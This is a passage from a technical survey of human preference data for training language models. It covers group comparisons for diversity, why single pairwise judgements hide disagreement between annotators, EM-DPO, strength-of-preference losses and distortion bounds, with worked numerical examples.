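| Measure | DPO | mDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Images: balance of gender (at most 0.50) | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Images: balance of race (at most 0.67) | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Stories: distance from an even spread of genres (lower is better) | 0.170 | 0.142 |
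| Stories: quality out of 14, judged by GPT-4o | 10.6 | 11.5 |

The group loss did better on every measure, but the gains were modest. In the fiction test, the winning groups came from a newer model and were also more varied, so the labels didn't separate quality from variety.

The last experiment concerned noise and general quality. Wang and colleagues took five responses to each prompt from Llama 3 70B and five from the smaller 8B version, and labelled the larger model's group the winner without anyone reading the responses. Many individual pairs were mislabelled because the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. Averaging over each group reduces this problem. If the larger model's response is better 70% of the time and quality is normally distributed, the average of its five responses is better than the smaller model's average 88% of the time.

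With these noisy labels, training on groups of two and three responses produced better models than training on single pairs. When GPT-4o judged the responses instead, the groups had no clear advantage. Wang and colleagues conclude that single pairs are best when labels are free of noise.

Noise in human labels isn't a strong reason to ask people for group judgements of quality. Ten responses can be compared as two groups of five or as five separate pairs. The amount of reading is the same, but without ties, the group comparison yields at most one bit of information, while the pairs can yield up to five. Group judgements are worth the lost information only for qualities that the other formats can't record.

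### Prompts with many good answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides data on how often several responses are equally good. Its dataset contains about 26,000 open-ended requests that real users sent to a chatbot. For each of 50 prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 responses, and annotators made 25 judgements on each of 10 pairs of responses. The resulting 18,750 ratings and 12,500 pairwise judgements provide far more per item than the three to five in HelpSteer3-Preference.

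Annotators often disagreed about which response was better, and the responses' average ratings were often similar, so the case of equal scores is realistic for these prompts. Reward models' scores matched human ratings less well among responses of similar quality, and training can magnify such errors. With β at 0.1, a spurious gap of 0.3 between two responses' scores multiplies the probability of one relative to the other by about 20.

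Jiang and colleagues found that models' outputs were very repetitive. They asked each of 25 models 50 times to write a metaphor about time. Nearly all the responses fell into two clusters, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. Across 100 prompts, the average similarity between a model's 50 responses to the same prompt was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Randomly paired responses from the whole collection score between 0.1 and 0.2.

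None of the 31,250 human judgements evaluates a group of responses. If all 25 annotators gave a river metaphor the highest rating, their ratings would not show whether the model wrote it in one of 50 attempts or in 40.

### What group judgements cost

At the prompt and response lengths that de Langis and colleagues measured, comparing two groups of five responses means reading about 1,440 words, four times as much as comparing two single responses. The annotator also has to keep ten texts in mind. In *A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation* (2026), students received half a dollar per example for judging groups of five outputs.

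Images are much quicker to compare. For *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) collected 24,591 annotations from 20 people, who took an average of 32 seconds to compare two sets of eight pictures. Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question. In a pilot with known answers, annotators were right 27% of the time when asked only which set was more diverse, 53% when the question named the attribute, such as the colour of the apples, and 78% when they were asked to count the different kinds first.

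These annotations were used to evaluate image generators. No comparably large set of human group comparisons seems to exist for training language models. The text studies are small and mostly test finished systems. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), five people chose the more diverse of two sets of sentences, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), annotators saw two columns of three responses. They were instructed to pick the other column if one was too poor to judge, so quality affected the diversity label by design. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested automatic measures on the largest text collection among these studies, which has about 6,000 sets of five responses written by crowd workers. Each set is labeled as high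 or low diversity, with no comparison between sets.

Paying more annotators wouldn't be enough, because a biased model may never produce a good group for them to choose. In *PopAlign*, a parallel project on images, Li, Singh and Grover (2024) found 6 women in a model's 100 pictures of "doctor" and none in its 100 pictures of "engineer". Two sets of five doctors drawn from that model would both be all male 54% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore made the winning sets with prompts such as "female engineer" and checked them with a classifier. They left human-curated sets for later work because of the cost.

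Language models can compare groups of responses more cheaply than human annotators can. *RISE-RL* (2026), for example, uses a model to judge which of two sets of six responses is more varied. In the study of sentence sets, GPT-4o agreed with individual annotators 80.6% of the time.

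## What single pairs hide about disagreement between annotators

For *Artificial Hivemind*, 25 people judged each pair of responses, and they often disagreed about which was better. Perhaps none of them cared much, or half strongly wanted the first response and half the second. If nobody cares, a developer can train the model to give either response, but if people are divided, the model ought to find out which kind of user it is talking to.

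If two explanations for disagreement between annotators predict exactly the same data, an analyst can't use that data to choose between them, however many annotators take part. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability.

In a common kind of preference data, each annotator judges a single pair. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, proved that it is impossible to determine from such data how tastes are distributed in the population, however many annotators there are. The distribution is identifiable under certain conditions if each annotator instead picks the best of three responses.

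### Opposed tastes cancel

In their model, a list of numbers $\psi$ describes each response, for example how long, formal or technical it is. Each annotator has a taste $\beta$, which is a list of weights for those numbers, and scores a response by the weighted sum. Each annotator's choices follow Bradley-Terry, and tastes vary across the population with density $f$. The share of people who prefer A to B is then

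$$P(A \succ B) = \int \sigma\big(\beta \cdot (\psi_A - \psi_B)\big)\, f(\beta)\, d\beta$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The proof is short. Suppose half the annotators have taste $\beta$ and the other half have the opposite taste, $-\beta$. If people in the first group prefer A with probability $p$, people in the second group prefer it with probability $1-p$, so the overall share is always one half. This holds for every pair and for every $\beta$, so strong tastes, weak tastes and complete indifference all produce the same data.

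Suppose three explanations of why the sky is blue differ only in how technical they are, with a feature value of −1 for the plain one, 0 for the medium one and 1 for the technical one. Half the annotators have a taste of +2 for this feature, and half have a taste of −2. Those with taste +2 prefer the technical explanation to the medium one 88% of the time, and those with taste −2 do so 12% of the time. Across all annotators, this pair splits 50–50, and so do the other two pairs.

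If each annotator instead picks the best of all three, the weights for someone with taste +2 are 7.39, 1 and 0.14, so that person picks the technical explanation 87% of the time, the medium one 12% and the plain one 2%. For someone with taste −2, the technical and plain percentages are reversed. The medium explanation therefore gets 12% of all choices, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent.

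### What exactly the pairs lose

The logistic function is one half plus a part that changes sign when its argument does: $\sigma(t) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh(t/2)$. Substituting this and matching each taste with its opposite gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac12 + \frac14 \int \tanh\!\left(\frac{\beta \cdot (\psi_A - \psi_B)}{2}\right) \big[f(\beta) - f(-\beta)\big]\, d\beta$$

Pair frequencies therefore depend only on the difference between the density of each taste and the density of its opposite. The problem also arises with uneven splits. Suppose 60% of annotators have taste +2 and 40% have taste −2, a difference of 20 points. The difference is the same if 20% have taste +2 and the other 80% are indifferent. Both populations prefer the technical explanation to the medium one 57.6% of the time, and they match on every other pair. An analyst who sees only single pairs can't tell whether 40%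 of annotators dislike technical answers or none do.

Economists met the same problem in data on yes-or-no choices. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2009) analyses a closely related model and describes when the density of tastes can still be recovered. If everyone likes some feature, or everyone dislikes it, then no two people have exactly opposite tastes. Wherever $f(\beta)$ is positive, $f(-\beta)$ is therefore zero, and the difference $f(\beta) - f(-\beta)$ equals $f(\beta)$. In economics that feature is often price, since buyers prefer to pay less.

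Suppose everyone who annotates a chatbot's responses gives correctness a weight of 1, but half give length a weight of +2 and half give it −2. When a correct response is paired with a wrong one that is one unit shorter, annotators who like length prefer the correct response 95% of the time and those who dislike length prefer it 27% of the time, which averages to 61%. If nobody cared about length, the figure would be 73%. Single pairs can therefore reveal the split over length, as long as some of them differ in both length and correctness.

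This exception probably covers many factual prompts, but a quality that everyone wants in a poem is harder to name. The exception also requires features that vary over an unlimited range. Gautier and Kitamura warn that the calculation is unstable, so small errors in the observed frequencies can become large errors in the estimated distribution.

### Why a third option helps

Suppose the three responses have features $-d$, 0 and $d$ for some small spacing $d$, and write $E[\cdot]$ for the average over annotators. The share who prefer the response at $d$ to the one at 0 is approximately

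$$\frac12 + \frac{d}{4}E[\beta] - \frac{d^3}{48}E[\beta^3]$$

and the share who pick the middle response out of three is approximately

$$\frac13 - \frac{d^2}{9}E[\beta^2]$$

Pairs reveal only the averages of odd powers of $\beta$, however many terms are included. These averages are all zero both in the population split between +2 and −2 and under indifference. The three-way choice adds the average of $\beta^2$, which is 4 in the split population and 0 under indifference. Further terms add the averages of the other even powers. Together, the odd and even averages, called moments, determine the distribution of $\beta$ unless its tails are very heavy.

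Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved the general result. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it, the distribution of tastes is identifiable if:

- each choice has at least three options;
- the features vary in every direction over some region around zero;
- annotators' tastes are independent of the responses they see;
- the moments of the distribution don't grow too fast.

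The theorem also takes the model for granted, with its linear scores, known features and logistic noise.

### Do the conditions hold for language models?

A linear score can't represent someone who likes medium-length answers best, because that person's score rises with length and then falls. An analyst can fix this by adding a feature for closeness to medium length, but must first know that such people exist. Chidambaram and colleagues leave nonlinear scores as an open question.

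The need for known features is a bigger problem, because nobody has a full list of the qualities people care about in a text. A developer could use a language model's internal representation, as Lee and colleagues did with 2,048 numbers per answer, but a taste would then be a list of 2,048 weights. A missing feature can also look like a split in tastes. In the example, if the medium explanation were badly written, everyone could have the same taste and still only 12% would pick it. But it would also win only 21% of its comparisons with either of the others, so a developer who collected both pairs and three-way choices could rule out bad writing as the cause.

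Fox and colleagues only need features to vary locally, so the responses don't have to be extreme. But smaller differences between responses require many more annotators. When the responses in the example are 1 unit apart, about 20 annotators are enough to put the expected share for the medium explanation two standard errors below a third. When they are 0.25 units apart, the expected share is 30.7%, and the same test takes about 1,300 annotators. Real texts also rarely differ in only one quality. A more technical explanation, for example, is often longer.

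Logistic noise implies that adding a third response never changes one person's odds of choosing between the other two. But some people may pick a middle option because it looks like a safe compromise. That would raise the middle option's share above 12% and make a divided population look more indifferent than it is.

If a developer assigns prompts at random, annotators' tastes are independent of the responses they compare. On Arena, visitors write their own prompts, so the two are related, since programmers judge responses to the questions programmers ask.

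Even when every condition holds, one choice per person describes tastes only at the moment of choosing. Suppose everyone switches at random between +2 and −2 from one judgement to the next. The medium explanation would again get 12% of the choices, although the annotators have no lasting differences. Distinguishing this case from lasting disagreement requires more than one answer from the same person. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether annotators' answers always reflect stable preferences, and argues that some reflect no underlying preference at all.

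### Two answers from the same person

The result about pairs assumes that each annotator gives one answer, or that nobody knows which answers came from the same person. That assumption causes as much of the loss as the pairs do. Each annotator in the example could instead judge two pairs, technical against medium and medium against plain, with both answers recorded as coming from the same person.

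| The two answers | Half +2, half −2 | All indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Technical over medium, medium over plain | 39.5% | 25% |
| Technical over medium, plain over medium | 10.5% | 25% |
| Medium over technical, medium over plain | 10.5% | 25% |
| Medium over technical, plain over medium | 39.5% | 25% |

Each question still splits 50–50, but in the divided population 79% of people lean the same way both times, compared with 50% under indifference. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) illustrates the same reasoning with a large set of coins that may be biased. If someone flips each coin twice and the four possible outcomes are equally common, almost all the coins must be fair. If many coins were biased, two matching flips would be more common than one head and one tail.

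The next table compares the formats on this example. Its last column gives roughly how many annotators are needed for the expected result to differ from indifference by two standard errors.

| What each annotator does | Result to look for | Half +2, half −2 | All indifferent | Annotators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges one pair | Prefers technical to medium | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |
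| Picks the best of three | Picks medium | 12% | 33% | 20 |
| Judges two linked pairs | Leans the same way twice | 79% | 50% | 12 |
| Ranks all three | Puts medium second | 77% | 33% | 5 |

In every row but the first, the annotator reads the same three explanations. Two linked pairs do better here than a best-of-three choice, and a ranking does best, partly because it is a set of linked answers. But the ranking helps only if the analyst doesn't split it into separate pairs. If InstructGPT's developers had split these rankings, every pair would have come out 50–50 and the reward model would have given all three explanations the same score. Splitting a ranking loses little precision when everyone shares the same taste, but here it removes all the evidence that people disagree.

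Two linked pairs can also do more than detect a split. If their features differ by $d_1$ and $d_2$, the chance that an annotator prefers the higher-feature response both times is approximately

$$\frac14 + \frac{d_1+d_2}{8}E[\beta] + \frac{d_1 d_2}{16}E[\beta^2]$$

The last term contains the even moment that single pairs miss, and further terms contain the other even moments. So if the pairs vary enough between annotators, two linked pairs per annotator identify the whole distribution of tastes. This requires the same conditions on tastes and features as the theorem for choices among three options. Chidambaram and colleagues state the negative result in their abstract for any finite amount of data per user, but they prove it only for one pair per user.

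Chidambaram and colleagues do consider linking answers from the same person, but only in large numbers. If an analyst knows how likely one person is to prefer A to B, the logarithm of the odds equals $\beta \cdot (\psi_A - \psi_B)$, which is a linear equation in that person's weights $\beta$. With $d$ features, $d$ sufficiently different pairs give $d$ equations that determine $\beta$ exactly. A taste with 2,048 weights would therefore take at least 2,048 pairs from one person, and more in practice, because a single answer shows which response the person chose but not how likely they were to choose it. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that this method requires too many comparisons from each annotator. That is true if the goal is to learn each person's taste, but learning how tastes are distributed across a large population takes far fewer answers from each person.

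The pairs need to vary. Tian and colleagues studied the case where each person has a fixed chance of giving one of two answers and gives $t$ independent answers. These answers determine only the first $t$ moments of the distribution of those chances across the population. With enough people, the best method has an error proportional to $1/t$, compared with $1/\sqrt{t}$ for tabulating each person's average. Some error remains however many people answer, because different populations can share their first $t$ moments.

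Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, use linked answers to separate lasting disagreement from noise without assuming Bradley-Terry or any features. They compare how often two different annotators disagree about a pair with how often the same annotator changes their answer. In the example, different annotators disagree about the technical and medium explanations 50% of the time, while the same annotator switches 21% of the time. The 29-point gap comes from stable differences between people. It would be zero if everyone were indifferent or if everyone's taste changed at random between answers. The method assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent given their taste, so people who remember their first answer would make disagreement look more stable than it is.

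Saravanan and colleagues also allow for people who have no preference and pick a side only because they have to. An option to abstain can show how common such people are, which linked answers can't. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting ordinary anonymous labels for most of the data and linked ones for a smaller subset.

### Assuming that there are only two types

An analyst can sometimes do without linked answers by assuming more about the population. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, assumed exactly two types of annotator, each following its own Bradley-Terry model. With at least five items, single unlinked pairs then almost always determine both sets of scores and the size of each group. This is plausible because five items form ten pairs, which give ten frequencies for nine unknowns (four score gaps for each type and the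 share of one type). Four items give only six frequencies for seven unknowns.

"Almost always" excludes a set of special cases that has zero volume among all possible scores, including exactly opposed tastes. The population split 60–40 between +2 and −2 matches the one with 20% at +2 and 80% indifferent on every pair, even though each has only two types. Real groups are unlikely to be exact opposites, but if they are close to it, the pair frequencies will be nearly the same, and telling the two populations apart will take a great many votes. The method also needs comparisons among the same five responses, whereas many datasets have one pair per prompt.

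Zhang and colleagues need only four items when they have full rankings or three-way choices. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) found that pairs and three-way choices together are usually enough for three items, if the analyst already knows each group's size.

### Finding types with EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues also built a training method, EM-DPO, which assumes a fixed number of hidden types and trains one language model for each. It repeats two steps:

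1. For each annotator, it estimates the probability of belonging to each type. It multiplies the type's current share of the population by the probability that the type's model gives to all of that annotator's answers, then rescales so that the results add up to one.
2. It updates the shares and trains each type's model with DPO, weighting every annotator's answers by the probability that the annotator belongs to that type.

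If the types were already known to be +2 and −2, an annotator who chose the technical explanation over the medium one would be of the +2 type with 88% probability. A second choice in the same direction would raise that to 98%. But single pairs can't show that these two types exist, because one indifferent type fits the data equally well.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested this with simulated people and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They used 990 short phrases such as "act wild and crazy", each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits. The simulated people were of three types. The first (30%) liked openness and extraversion and disliked neuroticism, the second (30%) had the opposite tastes, and the third (40%) liked conscientiousness and agreeableness. Each person made one choice, between two phrases in one version of the data and among three in the other.

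The table shows how often the trained models preferred the same phrase as each type. For methods that train several models, it uses the model that best suits each type.

| Method | First type | Second type (its opposite) | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate DPO models, true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
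| One DPO model for everybody | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Choices among three helped with the two opposed types, as the theory predicts. For the third type, EM-DPO did better with pairs, and the single model did better still. This makes sense because the first two types cancel out in pairwise data, leaving the third type's preferences as the only signal. Weighted by group size, EM-DPO's accuracy was 60% with choices among three and 58% with pairs, compared with 74% when the types were known.

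These differences are small relative to the likely noise. The paper's settings list 256 evaluation examples. If each figure is based on that many, its standard error is about 3 points, and only the 7-point gain for the first type stands out at all. The three-way data also had an extra phrase per choice, which helps even when tastes don't differ. No version of the experiment gave each person two linked pairs, so the results don't show whether the gain requires a third option.

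Another experiment in the same paper did use linked pairs. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, using opinion poll answers from each country. Each simulated person answered 32 questions, and each answer was paired with one rejected option. Compared with a single DPO model, EM-DPO was more accurate for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%) but less accurate for Indonesia (71.5% against 73.2%) and Mexico (74.7% against 75.4%). EM-DPO separated chosen from rejected answers by a wider margin for all four countries.

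### What a little information about annotators buys

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) asked how much a developer needs to know about annotators to train one model that maximises the average score across people with different preferences. They proved that anonymous pairs can't determine which response has the highest average, and that the usual kinds of estimator can't use these pairs to estimate how much the score gap between two responses varies from person to person.

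Knowing which two answers came from the same person is enough to estimate that variation approximately. The developer doesn't need the person's name, age or country. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict the chance that one annotator prefers the second response in each of two pairs. They then apply it to the same pair twice, so that no annotator has to answer a question again. Let $J_1$ be the predicted chance that someone would prefer B to A both times, and $J_2$ the chance of preferring B once and then A. The estimated variance of the score gap is

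$$V = \frac{J_1 - (J_1 + J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average score gap and $\sigma'$ the slope of the logistic function. For the technical and medium explanations, $J_1$ is 0.395, $J_1 + J_2$ is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25, which gives a variance of 2.3. The true value is 4. The formula understates strong disagreement because it treats the logistic curve as a straight line, but it gives 0 when everyone is indifferent, so it does tell the two cases apart.

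Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct DPO's loss. They tested the correction in an artificial problem with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three types of user. Ordinary DPO favoured responses in the middle, while the best model would have favoured responses to either side. The corrected version moved towards the best model, and stronger corrections than the theoretically recommended one moved it further. They didn't test this correction on a language model.

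Their language-model experiment assumed much more information, namely a label from every type of user on every pair. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF, with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. To get each training label, they drew new answers from the three simulated users until all three matched. Real annotators would have to judge the same pair repeatedly. Training on these labels instead of anonymous ones raised agreement with the average score from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO.

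Without such repetition, a method that learns only from agreement discards most of the data on divisive questions. For example, one person with taste +2 and one with −2 would agree about the technical and medium explanations only 21% of the time. Shirali and colleagues studied a broad class of losses that train the language model directly. They proved that with more than three types, any such loss that converges to the best model must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. Developers can avoid discarding these pairs by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but this requires more training and storage.

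Developers often already collect several answers from each annotator. Chidambaram and colleagues describe one pair per person as close to real practice. That may fit a website like Arena, where many visitors vote only a few times, but it doesn't fit paid annotation. About 40 contractors produced all of InstructGPT's rankings, and the annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference made at least 19 judgements each on average. A developer can link these answers by storing a random code for each annotator with every label.

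Annotator codes help only if the training method uses them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that, with the standard loss for anonymous comparisons, the data affect the result only through how often annotators chose each response in each pair. A developer who stores annotator codes but trains with that loss gets the same model as one who never recorded them.

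## Strength of preference in pairs and rankings

Linking each person's answers can show that people disagree, but a developer also needs to know how much each side cares. A ranking doesn't record this, because it gives only the order. One annotator might privately score the four explanations of the sky 9, 8.9, 8.8 and 1, and another 9, 3, 2 and 1, but both would submit the ranking A, B, C, D. The number of places between two responses doesn't measure strength of preference either, because it depends on which other responses were in the set.

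### When the majority's choice is worse on average

Suppose we measure utility, meaning how much a response is worth to someone, in the units of Bradley-Terry scores. If 60% of people prefer A to B by 2 units and the other 40% prefer B to A by 5, B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8. Under Bradley-Terry, the first group picks A 88% of the time and the second group picks A 0.7% of the time, so A wins 53% of all comparisons. A reward model that fits these votes scores A higher by 0.12, so training favours A even though its average utility is lower.

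If the 40% preferred B by 50 units instead of 5, B's average lead would grow to 18.8, but A would still win 53% of comparisons. People with a gap of 5 already choose B nearly every time, and each choice counts as only one win. Rankings have the same limit, because nobody can place B higher than first.

Average utility isn't the only reasonable goal. Someone who thinks the majority should decide would want A. Averaging also assumes that one person's 5 units are comparable with another person's 2.

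### How far training can fall short

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible damage with a ratio called distortion, which is the highest average utility any permitted model could reach divided by the average utility of the trained model. In the example, if everyone values their less preferred response at zero, A is worth 1.2 on average and B is worth 2.0, so a model that always answers A has a distortion of 1.67.

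They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that someone prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(\gamma(u_A - u_B))$, where $\gamma$ sets how sharply choices respond to utility. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}}$$

however many people take part. If people choose the best possible response over the worst 99% of the time, $\gamma$ is 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

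The proof uses an example with one good response among many mediocre ones. With $\gamma$ at 4.6, suppose 10.5% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0. The remaining 89.5% give the special response 0 and all others 0.05. The special response is worth 0.105 on average and each of the others 0.045. Yet votes on every pair split 50–50, so single votes cannot show which response is special. The split is even because the 10.5% nearly always choose the special response and everyone else chooses against it slightly more often than not.

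A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats in more than half of comparisons. RLHF and DPO do worse. For large $\gamma$, their worst-case distortion is at least about $\gamma$, twice the bound. It can grow exponentially with $\gamma$ when training has to keep the model close to its starting point. In the proof of this exponential growth, most comparisons involve a response that the starting model almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well but scores the two responses the model has to choose between wrongly. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the starting model, which is closer to normal practice.

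Even with rankings, the bound still holds for most methods. It applies to any method that gives little weight to a response that loses to every other response head to head. A tiny shift in the votes would make the special response above lose to all the others, so this rule, though it seems sensible, would then give that response little weight. A method without the rule might find the response by using how each person's answers relate to one another.

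### Why perfect annotators can leave less evidence

Strength of preference also matters when only one person's preferences count. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two models on three prompts. The first model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. The second has better style on the other two, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far better overall. They prove that no algorithm can always pick the preferred model from such comparisons alone.

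The model can't tell all prompts apart, so developers can't avoid these trade-offs by training it to do its best on every prompt. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, describe training as choosing which of a fixed set of existing skills the model applies to which prompts. They prove that for any starting model and any training method, there is some goal for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one, even with unlimited, error-free rankings. The shortfall is a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of skills.

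Strategies that do well overall but rarely win on a single prompt are especially at risk under RLHF. One example is backtracking to check earlier steps, which helps on hard problems but wastes time on easy ones. Zhao and colleagues picked two correct solutions to each of 50 reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, used in place of an annotator, chose the solution without backtracking in a large majority of cases.

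This theorem is compatible with the proof by Zhu and colleagues that pairs and rankings recover the true scores, because the two results make different assumptions about mistakes. An annotator who never errs picks the better response 100% of the time, whether the gap in scores is 0.1 or 5. A Bradley-Terry annotator picks it 52.5% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 99.3% of the time when it is 5. People err more when the gap is small, so the error rate can be used to measure the gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the better response wins. More accurate annotators can therefore provide less evidence about the strength of a preference.

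The conversion from frequency to strength depends on several assumptions about people:

- **Mistakes depend on importance.** An obvious spelling error and dangerous medical advice would both lose nearly every comparison, as Whitfill and Slocum point out. Xing's hidden differences break the link in the other direction, since they matter a lot but can split the votes evenly.
- **The analyst knows the curve.** Zhao and colleagues consider a rule under which A wins with probability $u_A/(u_A+u_B)$. Utilities of 0.02 and 0.01 then give 67%, and so do utilities of 0.8 and 0.4, although the second gap is 40 times as large. They proved that training can still fail badly under this rule.
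- **There are enough answers.** About 19 answers separate a gap of 1 from no gap by two standard errors. Separating a gap of 6 from a gap of 5 takes about 1,500.
- **The frequencies describe people who agree.** The 53% in the opening example looks the same as a gap of 0.12 that everyone shares.

### Asking the same person again

Repeated comparisons can deal with the last of these problems. Over ten comparisons, someone who prefers B by 5 units picks B every time with probability 94%, while someone who prefers A by 2 units picks A every time with probability 28%.

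In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) worked out how many repeats an analyst needs from each person on each task to rank language models by average utility. The number grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

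The obvious method needs far more repeats, on the order of 1/Δ². It estimates each person's gap, keeps the estimate within the possible range, and averages over people. When a gap is at the edge of the range, errors can only go inwards, so the average is biased. Two of the better methods use the series

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here $p^k$ is the chance that A wins the first $k$ comparisons, so an analyst can estimate each term from winning streaks. The first $d$ terms require only $d$ repeats, and the error from stopping there shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. In the 60–40 example, the average still favours A after nine repeats per person and switches to B at ten.

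Aiyer and Shao also propose a "Russian Roulette" method, under which few people have to answer ten times. It draws a random stopping point for each person and gives the later terms extra weight to make up for those who stopped early. The average number of comparisons per person stays below a constant, however small Δ is. In simulations with five models, it ranged from 1 to 2.24.

The method needs a known value of $\gamma$ and independent repeated answers from the same person, but people who remember their first answer can't answer independently again. A leaderboard could show them new texts from the same two models, but the quality of the texts would vary too. Arena also has few votes per person. Its January 2024 data contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and only votes on the same task would count as repeats.

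### The sign estimator

Another approach keeps single votes and changes the loss. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows why the usual loss misjudges people's average tastes. If the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the usual fit recovers a weighted average of those tastes, weighting each person by the average of $p(1-p)$ over the pairs, where $p$ is the person's probability of choosing one response over the other. Since $p(1-p)$ shrinks as a preference gets stronger, people with strong preferences get less weight.

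The estimator chooses scores whose order agrees with as many votes as possible, regardless of how lopsided the votes are. It recovers the order by average utility if tastes are symmetric around their mean, as in a bell curve. The 60–40 population isn't symmetric, so the estimator would still pick A. For a single pair, both losses score the majority's choice higher. They differ when the reward model has to score many pairs by the same features and can't match the vote frequency in every pair.

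Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 43,834 pairs with 200 simulated people, whose choices GPT-4o-mini predicted from survey answers. The usual loss put 12–13% of pairs in a different order from average utility, and the sign estimator reduced this to 8%. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorted people into types, even though that method used information about which answers came from the same person. The simulated tastes did not meet the symmetry condition, so the estimator can help even when its guarantee does not hold.

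### Grades and the losses that use them

Developers can also just ask how much better a response is. Suppose the 60% always mark A "slightly better" and the 40% always mark B "much better", which count as 1 and 3 on the HelpSteer scale. The average grade favours B by 0.6. Whether the reward model does too depends on the loss:

| Loss | What it does with the grade | Fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Ignores it | A ahead by 0.41 |
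| Margin | Subtracts it from the score gap inside the logistic function | A ahead by 0.40 |
| Scaled | Multiplies the loss by it | B ahead by 0.69 |
| Squared error | Fits the score gap to it | B ahead by 0.60 |

The margin loss, which Meta used for Llama 2, sets a larger target gap between the scores when the grade is higher. But one comparison can have only a limited effect on the scores, however high its grade, and here the 60% still outweigh the 40%. The scaled loss counts "much better" as three votes.

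HelpSteer's data cleaning can remove strong minority preferences before training starts. If three of five annotators mark A "slightly better" and two mark B "much better", it drops the two ratings for B, and the pair enters the dataset as "A is slightly better".

Grades also measure strength of preference only roughly. If the 60% had chosen "better" (2) instead of "slightly better", the average would have been zero. "Much better" is the top of the scale, so it covers gaps of both 5 and 50.

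The simplest way to grade the strength of a preference is to allow ties. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling annotators to declare a tie unless one response is significantly better, but caution that this works only where a coarse idea of success is enough. In the medical example, both style improvements would become ties and the corrected error would be the only win. A ranking that allows ties gains the same information, but all differences above the threshold still look alike.

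### Ratings compared with preferences

To compare formats fairly, researchers need both ratings and preferences for the same responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) provides both. Annotators rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, then graded how strongly they preferred one of the two responses. As in HelpSteer3-Preference, they couldn't declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences.

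Grades for strength of preference had a correlation of 0.90 with differences in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Direct comparison therefore detects small differences that a five-point rating misses. Annotators agreed only moderately on the direction and strength of preference together, with a kappa of 0.49 before any filtering.

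The researchers then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs in which the better response is known.

| What the reward model learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direction of preference only | 91.5% |
| Direction and strength, margin loss | 91.5% |
| Direction and strength, scaled loss | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
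| Ratings, then direction only | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then direction and strength, scaled loss | 93.7% |

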